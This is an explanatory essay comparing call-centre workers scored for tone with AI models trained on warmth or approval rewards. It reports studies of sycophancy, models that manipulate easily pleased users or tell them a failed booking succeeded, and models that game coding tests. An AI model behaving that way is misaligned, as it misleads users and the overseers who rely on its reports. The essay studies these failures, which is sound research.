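The aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. This may be because users often react warmly to a friendly goodbye, so a model can collect more of these reactions by saying goodbye more often. Renzo Bahala's method of coaxing callers into saying "perfect" was similar. The signs of hacking were clearest in the version that gave the prediction the most weight.

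Real people responded more warmly to the trained models in this experiment, which answers an objection to the simulations. But the experiment measured the same reaction that the reward model had learned to predict, so more "Love" reactions could mean either that people got better help with their relationships or that the model flattered them more.

*PERM* (2026) scores empathy from the viewpoints of the supporter, the person seeking support and a bystander. In a user study, participants who didn't know which system had written each reply preferred PERM's 70% of the time. This is better evidence than a score from the simulator used in training, but the participants judged the replies before anyone had acted on them.

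*Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism: training on human ratings teaches models which comforting phrases people rate highly, but not whether the comfort helped. None of these experiments appears to have contacted users later to ask. Someone who wanted advice about a job or a marriage could judge the response quite differently a few weeks later.

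## What do models lose when trained for warmth or approval?

People make three claims about what goes wrong when developers train a model to be pleasant: a warm style makes the model less accurate, users' approval is a poor guide to whether an answer helped them, and, more alarmingly, a model trained for approval learns to pick out the users who are easiest to please. All three concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, but they rest on different experiments, and one could be true without the others.

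### Warm answers and factual errors

The main evidence that warmth reduces accuracy comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT answers in 1,617 real conversations, telling it to make them warmer but keep the facts the same. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five existing models on the rewritten answers. The models ranged from Llama-8b, which can run on a good home computer, to GPT-4o.

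The warm models made more errors than their originals on all four types of question tested. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, so a model that used to get 20 answers in 100 wrong would now get about 27 wrong.

In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, researchers asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he killed himself in Berlin. The warm model began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and claimed that declassified American documents supported the idea.

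The gap between the warm and original models changed when the question included something personal:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The researchers added a false belief by appending a line such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. The extra errors in those rows therefore include cases of sycophancy, in which the model would have answered correctly if the user had not suggested a wrong answer.

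The paper's abstract and the university's press release both say errors rose by 10 to 30 points. That range can't be the average, so it must come from particular models and conditions. For an ordinary question, 7.4 is the better figure.

Standard tests would have missed most of this. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were somewhat shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors to 7.0 points.

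### Was it the warmth?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the larger models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These "cold" models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Using the system prompt (a model's standing instructions) to ask for warmth, without any training, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

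This is good evidence, but a cold style may protect accuracy, since a short, direct answer leaves less room for hedging. The study lacks a comparison with a model trained on the same answers before anyone rewrote them. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, made that comparison with three small models and about ten times as many conversations. On the trivia, common-falsehood and medical question sets that both studies used, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points after training on warm answers and 6.3 points after training on the unaltered ones.

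Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the damage came from training on chatty, many-turn conversations and then testing on single factual questions. That seems right for their models, but it doesn't explain why cold training on the same kind of conversation left Ibrahim and colleagues' larger models unharmed. Small models may be easier to damage, as Llama-8b's loss of general knowledge suggests. Shi and colleagues also didn't test these particular models on questions from upset users, where Ibrahim and colleagues found some of their widest gaps. It is fair to say that training on uniformly warm text can make a model less accurate, but we can't say how much of the loss is due to the warmth until somebody trains a large model on the unaltered answers and tests it on sad users with false beliefs.

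### Imitation is not optimization

In the Oxford experiment, researchers trained models to imitate warm text and tested the versions saved after two passes through the examples. They didn't reward the models for pleasing anyone, and no algorithm searched for replies that would raise a score. The extra errors therefore aren't reward hacking, and they provide little evidence of how far a model would go if it were trained with an affect reward.

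Training a model to adopt a style may also change its other habits. Ibrahim and colleagues think the reason may be that people often avoid contradicting each other when they are being warm, and that models learn this association from human writing. If so, changing a chatbot's personality can make it less accurate even if the developer has never used an affect reward. Adding such a reward could make the problem worse by directly favouring agreement, but it could help if the developer also rewards correct answers.

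A little direct evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model used in RLVER, with a reward for empathy and smaller terms for length and quality. Its empathy improved, but it recalled fewer facts, contradicted its own beliefs more often under pressure, and became slightly more sycophantic. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it was a single run on one small model. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that RLVER's models stayed accurate with upset users.

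### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known failure involving approval was a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

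A small change in the weight given to approval can be enough to change which reply training favours. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.70 to 0.66. At 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.65, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

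The update passed most of its checks. It generally did well on fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, came closest to noticing the problem when they reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results despite their unease.

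By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version of the model, which took about a day.

The user trial, like the test with "Love" reactions, measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it could hardly have caught the problem. Still, the account doesn't prove that the thumbs data caused the change, because OpenAI altered several things at once and has not published a comparison with a version trained without those data.

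Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, consider blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, and give more weight to testers' impressions even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users. In an earlier post about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. This should help with advice that people soon regret, but it could miss flattery that keeps people satisfied for years, such as a flattering account of their own divorce.

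Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions isolates the effect of an approval reward better, because the three versions of its model differed only in how much weight the reward had. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that the score from a separate helpfulness reward model, trained on expert judgements, fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. An assistant often finds out what a user needs by asking a follow-up question, but users seldom give these questions a "Love" reaction.

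### Advice that people like

None of this shows that approval leads people to make worse decisions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined that question more directly, in quarrels between people.

Researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but on average the models endorsed what the poster had done in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

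Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such endorsements affect people. In two, participants imagined they had written one of four of these posts and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds of chat discussing a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

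| Effect of the sycophantic replies | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the model for similar questions. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

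This is the clearest evidence that approval is a poor proxy for benefit, since people preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship. But the study compared replies that endorsed the person's behaviour with replies that disapproved of it, with no neutral group, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would have been on their own. In the real conflicts, no outsider had established who was at fault, so some people may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation and didn't check whether anyone later made peace.

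One of the imagined-conflict experiments also compared warm, human-like replies with neutral ones. The difference in style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Endorsement was harmful whether or not it sounded friendly, so a developer can't fix sycophancy by making a model sound more formal. The claims about warmth and approval are therefore worth separating.

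Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might be distorting users' beliefs, making their moral judgements for them or taking over their personal decisions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

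Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. A developer who trained on user approval or on the preference model's scores would get little protection against disempowering replies and might encourage them. Still, people who hand over a decision may simply be grateful for the help, and not all of them are worse off.

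### Finding the users who are easiest to please

A reward based on approval can push a model to treat users differently. Suppose 2% of users reward a chatbot for encouraging a bad habit, while the other 98% reward it for honest advice. With invented numbers, honest advice earns 1 from the 98% and −0.5 from the 2%, while encouragement earns −1 from the 98% and 1 from the 2%. Giving everyone honest advice earns 0.97 on average, and encouraging everyone earns −0.96. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart earns 1.00. A training algorithm can still find this 0.03 gain over honest advice for everyone, even though it is too small to stand out on a dashboard.

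*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a chatbot trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate the users who are susceptible to it. The study was a simulation in which language models played the users and gave the feedback. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Some users were "gameable", with descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still giving the rest proper advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

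In another setting, the chatbot had to book travel with a tool that always failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had worked, since they couldn't see the error. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk people out of their trips instead. Mixing in ordinary safety training didn't help much in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data. But it did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem had gone away. When only 2% of users were gameable, those tests showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model.

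This was an early result from small models and simulated users. The researchers decided which users would reward bad advice, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. The researchers also made those users fairly easy to tell apart from the rest.

Later work has tested parts of the argument. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and user ratings suggest that some real users approve of harmful replies. This supports the simulation's main assumption, though vulnerable users aren't necessarily the ones who reward bad advice. Meta's approval reward had its largest effect in emotional conversations, but Meta didn't report whether the model treated vulnerable people differently in those conversations. No published study seems to have trained a model on real users' feedback and then checked for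 such a difference.

Current models vary a great deal in how they treat vulnerable users. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) measured how often 15 assistants pushed such users in tests of manipulation. GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most about 2% of cases in every condition, while Gemini-3-Flash ranged from 16% to 95% across conditions. The tests didn't involve training on feedback and don't show what caused the difference, but they do show that a capable model need not behave this way.

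### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

One approach is to teach a model when to be warm. Shi and colleagues built a set of 4,803 training examples that resembled the tasks in their tests, and gave each kind of task its own tone: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine and safety, firm for users who wanted agreement, and warm for emotional support. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same requests with warm answers throughout. Neither kind of training did as much damage as the chat data had. The clearest difference between them was in a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure (a higher score means more honest answers):

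| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Matching the tone was better than uniform warmth for all three models, but only Qwen3 ended up more honest than it began. However, the uniformly warm models almost always scored highest for empathy, and did as well or better on medical knowledge and common falsehoods. Sycophancy also remained severe. Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers more than doubled, from 3.7% to 9.6%, but over 90% of its answers were still sycophantic.

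The training also reduced how much emotional remarks hurt Llama's accuracy. When Shi and colleagues added one to medical reasoning questions, the original model's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes suggested crisis services instead of answering. After either kind of training, the drop was only about 4 points.

The best evidence on larger and newer models comes from Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, who scored sycophancy and coldness separately. A language model played a user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages, and a second model judged the conversation. A reply counted as cold if, for example, it ignored or distorted what the user had shared about their feelings. With ordinary instructions, the eight models tested failed the sycophancy test in 26% to 64% of conversations, and seven of them were cold in 5.5% or fewer. Almost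 all the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them.

The researchers then changed the system prompt. One version told the models to put accuracy first, and another asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. These are the failure rates for two of the models:

| Model and test | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy first | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
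| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, coldness | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, sycophancy | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6-Astra, coldness | 0.9% | 15.5% | under 1% |

The balanced prompt cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models tested with it, without making any of them colder. This shows that the models could already be kind and truthful in the same conversation much more often than they were by default. The accuracy-first prompt reduced sycophancy further, but the models often ignored people's distress. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have rated it the best of the three prompts and shipped a model with this problem.

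Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the balanced prompt against the same rules the judge applied, so it would probably do less well elsewhere. Because they deliberately chose difficult conversations, the failure rates don't measure how often these models flatter people in everyday use. GPT-6-Astra's rate was among the lowest, but the test didn't include the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew, so the results don't show how much the company's models have improved since then.

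## Which lessons carry over from call-centre workers to AI models?

The comparison between call-centre workers and AI models depends on an argument with three premises:

1. The score leaves out part of the target.
2. Raising the score is cheaper than serving the target.
3. Somebody rewards the worker or model for the score.

If all three are true, the score should rise without a matching rise in the target. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the same argument to corporations, whose reward is profit and which sometimes find ways "to act immorally but legally".

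### Are the premises true?

The first premise is true of nearly every score, but it is too weak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that equals the true value of an answer plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the highest-scoring answer is still the best one because the ranking is right. What a score leaves out does harm only if it changes which behaviour scores highest. Sentiment scores fail this stricter test when a cheerful wrong answer scores higher than a hesitant right one, and reward models fail it when they score flattery above honest advice.

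The second premise is usually true of workers, because a trick takes them less time and effort than solving the customer's problem. Asking "Would Tuesday be perfect?" takes a second, while sorting out a refund may take 20 minutes. But some tricks are unpleasant to perform. One agent told Hultgren that he wouldn't ask the company's set question because it felt insincere.

For a model, the closest equivalent to a worker's effort is how much training has to change the model before a behaviour becomes common. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained small models on programming problems where cheating was possible. In two models, cheating began when the true reward stopped rising, perhaps because honest improvement had become hard. In two others, it began as the true reward fell, but the cheating may have caused that fall. The models also cheated less on harder problems, probably because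 cheating was harder on those problems too.

The third premise differs most between the two cases. According to *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), an incentive has no effect if it doesn't enter an agent's decision problem. A worker who has never heard of the sentiment score won't change their behaviour to raise it. A model in training doesn't need to know about its reward, because the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely anyway. After training, a score on a dashboard doesn't affect the model until somebody uses the score to retrain it, replace it or change its instructions.

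The premise is therefore false for a finished chatbot that a company only monitors, and for the warm models in the Oxford experiment, which learned by imitation. Where it is true, it can matter a lot. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a sibling model with more reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. This is one pair of models on one test, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

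### How the two optimizers differ

Even if all three premises are true, how large the gap will be and how soon it will appear depend on who or what is doing the optimizing. In the table, a "milder" test strains the score less than training a model would, and a "harsher" test strains it more.

| Difference | Worker | Model in training | The human case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | One attempt at each call | Many attempts at the same request | Milder |
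| Access to the scoring rule | Can understand an explanation, but often gets late or unclear feedback | Gets a reward for its attempts, but usually can't see the rule | Mixed |
| Fatigue | Gets tired and upset | Does not tire | Harsher |
| Own values | May refuse a dishonest trick | Has learned dispositions that training can change | Milder |
| Concern for the caller | Often strong | May behave considerately, but training can weaken this | Milder |
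| Objecting or quitting | Can complain, organise or leave | Can't leave, and training can remove its objections | Mostly milder |
| Spread of a trick | From one worker to another | To every conversation the model has | Milder |

If workers game a sentiment score even though they have a conscience and few chances to experiment, developers should expect a similar score to cause at least as much trouble in training. But a call centre where nobody games the score is weak evidence that the same score would be a safe reward for a model, because the workers may simply be considerate. Failures caused by pressures that are harder on people than on models, such as fatigue, may not carry over at all.

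AI models can be given far more trials than call-centre workers. A worker who takes 50 calls a day, 20 days a month, handles 12,000 calls a year and can't repeat any of them. In one experiment described below, researchers chose from up to 60,000 answers to the same request.

It is harder to say whether lessons about access to the rule carry over. Workers can learn a trick from one conversation with a colleague, whereas an algorithm has to find it by trial and error. Workers can sometimes also edit the record. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender where human debt collectors labelled their own calls, and a "promise to pay" label let them keep the case for longer. The company fined them 300 yuan for each false label, about 6% of the average monthly salary.

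Values are also less dependable in a model than in a worker, at least when they come from an instruction. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned during training that it could pass a coding test by writing its own version of the test. It then used this trick, with an incorrect solution, in 49.8% of its answers, and in 53.6% when the prompt explicitly prohibited it. Workers can also ignore a rule against cheating, but many would follow it.

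Quitting limits the harm of sentiment scoring for the workers who leave, but perhaps not for the call centre. If those who most dislike performing for the software quit first, the remaining staff may be the ones most willing to game it.

When a model learns a trick for raising its score, the trick reaches every user at once, while sales staff at British Gas had to pick up tricks by listening in on a successful neighbour. Repairs to a model also spread quickly. A call centre can't return its staff to their earlier habits, but OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in about a day.

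### Measuring how far is too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as answers are optimized more strongly against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimized answers against the proxies and checked how the gold model scored the results.

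One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a request and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The larger n is, the further the chosen answers get from what the model would normally write. Researchers measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d defined as √KL, the gain in the gold score was close to

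R = d(α − βd)

Here α is how quickly optimization helps at first, and β is how quickly the benefit turns into harm. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

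Choosing from 60,000 answers instead of 148 would lose a third of the gain, even though the proxy's score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, their other method, the formula was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

Random error alone can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus ordinary random error, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would always raise the average gold score, though by less than the proxy score rose. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimization leads to kinds of answer that the proxy's training data didn't cover.

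Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. A language model with five times as many parameters did not make over-optimization worse, so a stronger optimizer doesn't necessarily exploit its proxy more. However, the comparison covered only two model sizes, both very small by current standards.

The experiment also didn't measure how labels fail to match what people want, which is one of the main problems in call centres. It measured how a proxy fails to match those labels.

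### What newer studies add

Over-optimization also appears with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that over-optimization persists with these methods, with ordinary training from human feedback, and with selection among finished answers.

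More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL. If the gain followed √(log M) exactly, using 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The formula also implies that developers should raise K only in line with log M, because pushing further risks over-optimization. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human preferences or by actually training a language model against the proxies.

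A limit on KL may not be enough protection. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that answers legal questions. By step 45 of 476, KL was only about 0.007, but accuracy on 84 test questions had fallen from 50% at step 15 to 33%. After full training, answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only four right that it had previously got wrong. The answers sounded more professional as they became less reliable, which is close to what critics fear from tone scoring.

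The rise-and-fall curve isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes research in which a flawed proxy leads to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. Nobody seems to have measured the curve for call-centre workers, so we don't know how large a bonus for tone has to be before it starts to harm callers.

Workers provide better evidence about a kind of gaming that these curves leave out. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between shifting effort towards what the evaluator checks and producing work that is harder to evaluate. It names the second kind after the social scientist Donald Campbell, and conjectures that more capable AI systems will move towards it. Renzo Bahala's habit of prompting callers to say "perfect" is close to the second kind. Gao and colleagues thought their models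 were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

### Following a bad rule

A worker or model can also cause harm by doing exactly what the employer asks. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* (Fang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes two randomised field experiments, run at a loan-collection company, on how well people and AI follow instructions about emotion. Callers had instructions to show either positive or negative emotions to borrowers, who did not know when the caller was an AI.

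The AI agents displayed both kinds of emotion more accurately than the human workers. They also collected 49 to 94% more money when the instructed emotion suited the borrower, which meant positive emotions for borrowers who were slightly behind and negative emotions for those who were repeatedly late. The AI's advantage was larger when the suitable emotion was negative. When the instructed emotion was unsuitable, the AI collected less than people did, which Fang and colleagues attribute to its "unwavering adherence" to the instruction.

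It is tempting to conclude that workers protect a company from its own bad rules. A collector who hears that a borrower has just lost a job may drop the stern voice, while the AI keeps using it. But the same pattern would appear if workers were merely inconsistent. Take an invented case where following a suitable rule gains 40 units of money, following an unsuitable one loses 40, and ignoring either has no effect:

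| | Obeys suitable / unsuitable rules | Result of suitable rule | Result of unsuitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95% / 95% | +38 | −38 |
| Inconsistent workers | 60% / 60% | +24 | −24 |
| Workers who use judgement | 80% / 40% | +32 | −16 |

Both groups of workers do worse than the AI under a good rule and better under a bad one, so researchers can't tell from the amounts collected whether the workers used judgement. They would need to check whether workers disobeyed unsuitable instructions more often than suitable ones.

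This difference affects whether an employer should trust workers or an AI to apply its rules. In this example, inconsistent workers do better than the AI only if more than half the rules are bad, while workers who use judgement do better if more than about 21% are bad. Human disobedience can therefore help even when most rules are sensible, but only if people disobey the bad ones.

A third possibility is that workers obeyed the bad instructions but made up for them in other ways, such as by offering a better argument for paying. In that case, workers still protect the company by using their judgement, but they do so without disobeying.

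"Suitable" here also means suitable for collecting money. Sounding angry at a borrower who repeatedly pays late may bring in more money, but the borrower may then go without something they need. A worker who softens the call would protect the borrower from a rule that benefits the company, and the worker's measured performance would be worse as a result. The risk with an AI model is that it would carry out a harmful emotional strategy more reliably than any workforce, because no worker is on the call to feel uncomfortable about it.

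### When borrowers can tell

Choi and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about AI debt collectors. The Chinese lender left debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with AI permanently and moved larger ones to people by the sixth day after the missed payment. The researchers compared debts just above and just below this limit. After about a month, the AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount, and after a year it was still about 5 points behind.

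The lender also ran a randomised experiment with larger debts. People called half of the borrowers throughout, while AI called the others for the first few days before people took over. The group that started with AI was 12 points behind by day 5. The gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 but barely narrowed over the following 11 months. Borrowers who had started with AI were 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

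Choi and colleagues suspect that promises to a machine feel less binding. On the first call they answered, borrowers who spoke to the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word.

This is compatible with Fang and colleagues' result because the two AI systems were very different. Borrowers could easily recognise the voice of the lender's AI as synthetic. It sorted their replies into seven categories and relied on scripts, while the human callers had templates but did not have to follow them closely. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the AI being less flexible from the effect of it being easier to identify as a machine.

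Some people may prefer a machine for an embarrassing call. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* reports research that found this in Europe, though people in Spain and Poland more strongly preferred human contact where trust and empathy were involved. Feeling less judged may also make it easier not to pay.

### The same words from a machine

Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang tested whether the sympathetic language that companies teach their staff also works for chatbots. The University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026) describes three experiments, including one with a live chatbot based on a large language model. When the chatbot acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions, it often provoked reactance, the resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their control or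 cross a boundary. Customers then saw the chatbot as less competent and rated the service lower. According to the university's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026), empathy from a human employee still worked. Neither article gives the size of the effects.

Other experiments show that this isn't always true. In *No Hard Feelings*, participants talked to an empathic or non-empathic voice assistant in a service conversation that either went wrong or didn't. Empathy increased satisfaction and reduced verbal aggression, and the effects were larger when the conversation went wrong. Earlier laboratory results in *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022) suggested that sympathy helps when it is about a customer's bad experience with a product but hurts when it is about the chatbot's own failure. That distinction is plausible but doesn't explain why the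 voice assistant's empathy helped most when the service conversation itself went wrong.

People may be reacting partly to the source of a reply rather than its words. Inzlicht's *The AI Empathy Paradox* describes four studies in which people could choose an empathetic reply from a human or from ChatGPT. They chose the human 57 to 62% of the time, but they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard.

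These results limit what developers can borrow from call centres. A checklist that rewards "I share your frustration" may work for human workers, but the same sentence may annoy customers who know that software wrote it. A sentiment model that scores only the words would rate the sentence the same in both cases. A reward based on real customers' reactions might reflect the annoyance, but simulated customers may not react to a machine's sympathy as people would.

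### Does the analogy mislead?

A critic could say that the analogy depends on two meanings of "reward". An employer offers a worker money, and the worker understands the offer and decides how to respond. A training algorithm only makes some of a model's outputs more likely. Most of what researchers know about scored workers concerns resentment, fatigue, fairness and pride, none of which has to exist in a model, so the critic would call it misleading to apply those findings to models. Goodhart's law does carry over, but on this view the analogy is unnecessary there, because researchers can study the law directly in models, with far more control than anyone has over a call centre.

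The critic is right about the psychology. Evidence that unions reduce workers' exhaustion doesn't help anyone train a model, and we can't predict how much a model will game a score from how much workers do. Gao and colleagues' curves and their successors are much better for predicting this.

But many of the problems in call centres come from the score itself, and would arise whether a worker or a model was trying to raise it. If annotators mistake manners for feelings, the error will carry into a model's reward as easily as into a worker's score. Call centres also have real customers, whose problems continue after the conversation ends, whereas most experiments with affect rewards have used simulated users and ended with the chat. Some call-centre tricks work by getting the customer to say things that score well, and a test that looked only at a model's replies could miss similar tricks.

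The analogy is closest for the people who decide whether to trust the score, because they are human in both cases. Thistle trusted its scorecard over some managers' general impressions of calls, and OpenAI trusted its test results over its expert testers' unease. We don't know whether the Thistle managers' impressions were better than the scorecard, but OpenAI's testers had noticed a real problem that the tests missed.

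## Which safeguards keep a score of feeling useful?

Some safeguards reduce the pressure to raise a score, and others add information the score lacks. An employer usually needs both kinds, because lowering the stakes won't fix software that misinterprets an accent, and even corrected software will soon become inaccurate if workers earn money by getting round it.

### Coaching instead of pay

The simplest safeguard is to use scores for coaching and keep them out of pay and discipline. A worker who gains nothing from a high score has little reason to coax callers into saying "perfect". But the employer loses a way to motivate people, and some workers may ignore advice that has no consequences.

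*Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) surveyed 2,100 American call-centre workers, all represented by the same union. About 70% thought their employers used monitoring mainly to discipline them. Stress was higher among workers who could earn bonuses for individual performance and lower among those with team bonuses.

At one employer, 51% of workers said monitoring helped them develop their skills, and 41% felt emotionally drained every day. At another, the figures were 25% and 62%. But workers at the first company also had a higher opinion of their training, and 19% feared losing jobs to outsourcing within the US, compared with 79% at the second, so the way managers used the monitoring may explain only part of the difference in exhaustion.

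O'Brady and Doellgast's later paper uses 1,894 responses from the same survey, so it isn't independent evidence. Exhaustion was lower among workers who thought the metrics were reasonable (a correlation of −0.41, or about 17% of the variation in exhaustion) and among those who said monitoring helped them develop (−0.33, or about 11%). Only 5.4% of the workforce replied, and exhausted workers may judge the same metrics more harshly. The survey didn't test whether the scores were accurate. The argument that low stakes protect accuracy is based mostly on economic theory, though it fits the gains that Fouarge and colleagues found when trainers chose what to pass on.

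Team scores are a compromise because they weaken both the incentive to game calls and the incentive to serve callers well. If ten people share a bonus equally, a worker who does either keeps only a tenth of the gain. In an interview for *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), O'Brady described cases in Germany and Italy where employers may monitor only teams. He said managers often agreed with the arrangement.

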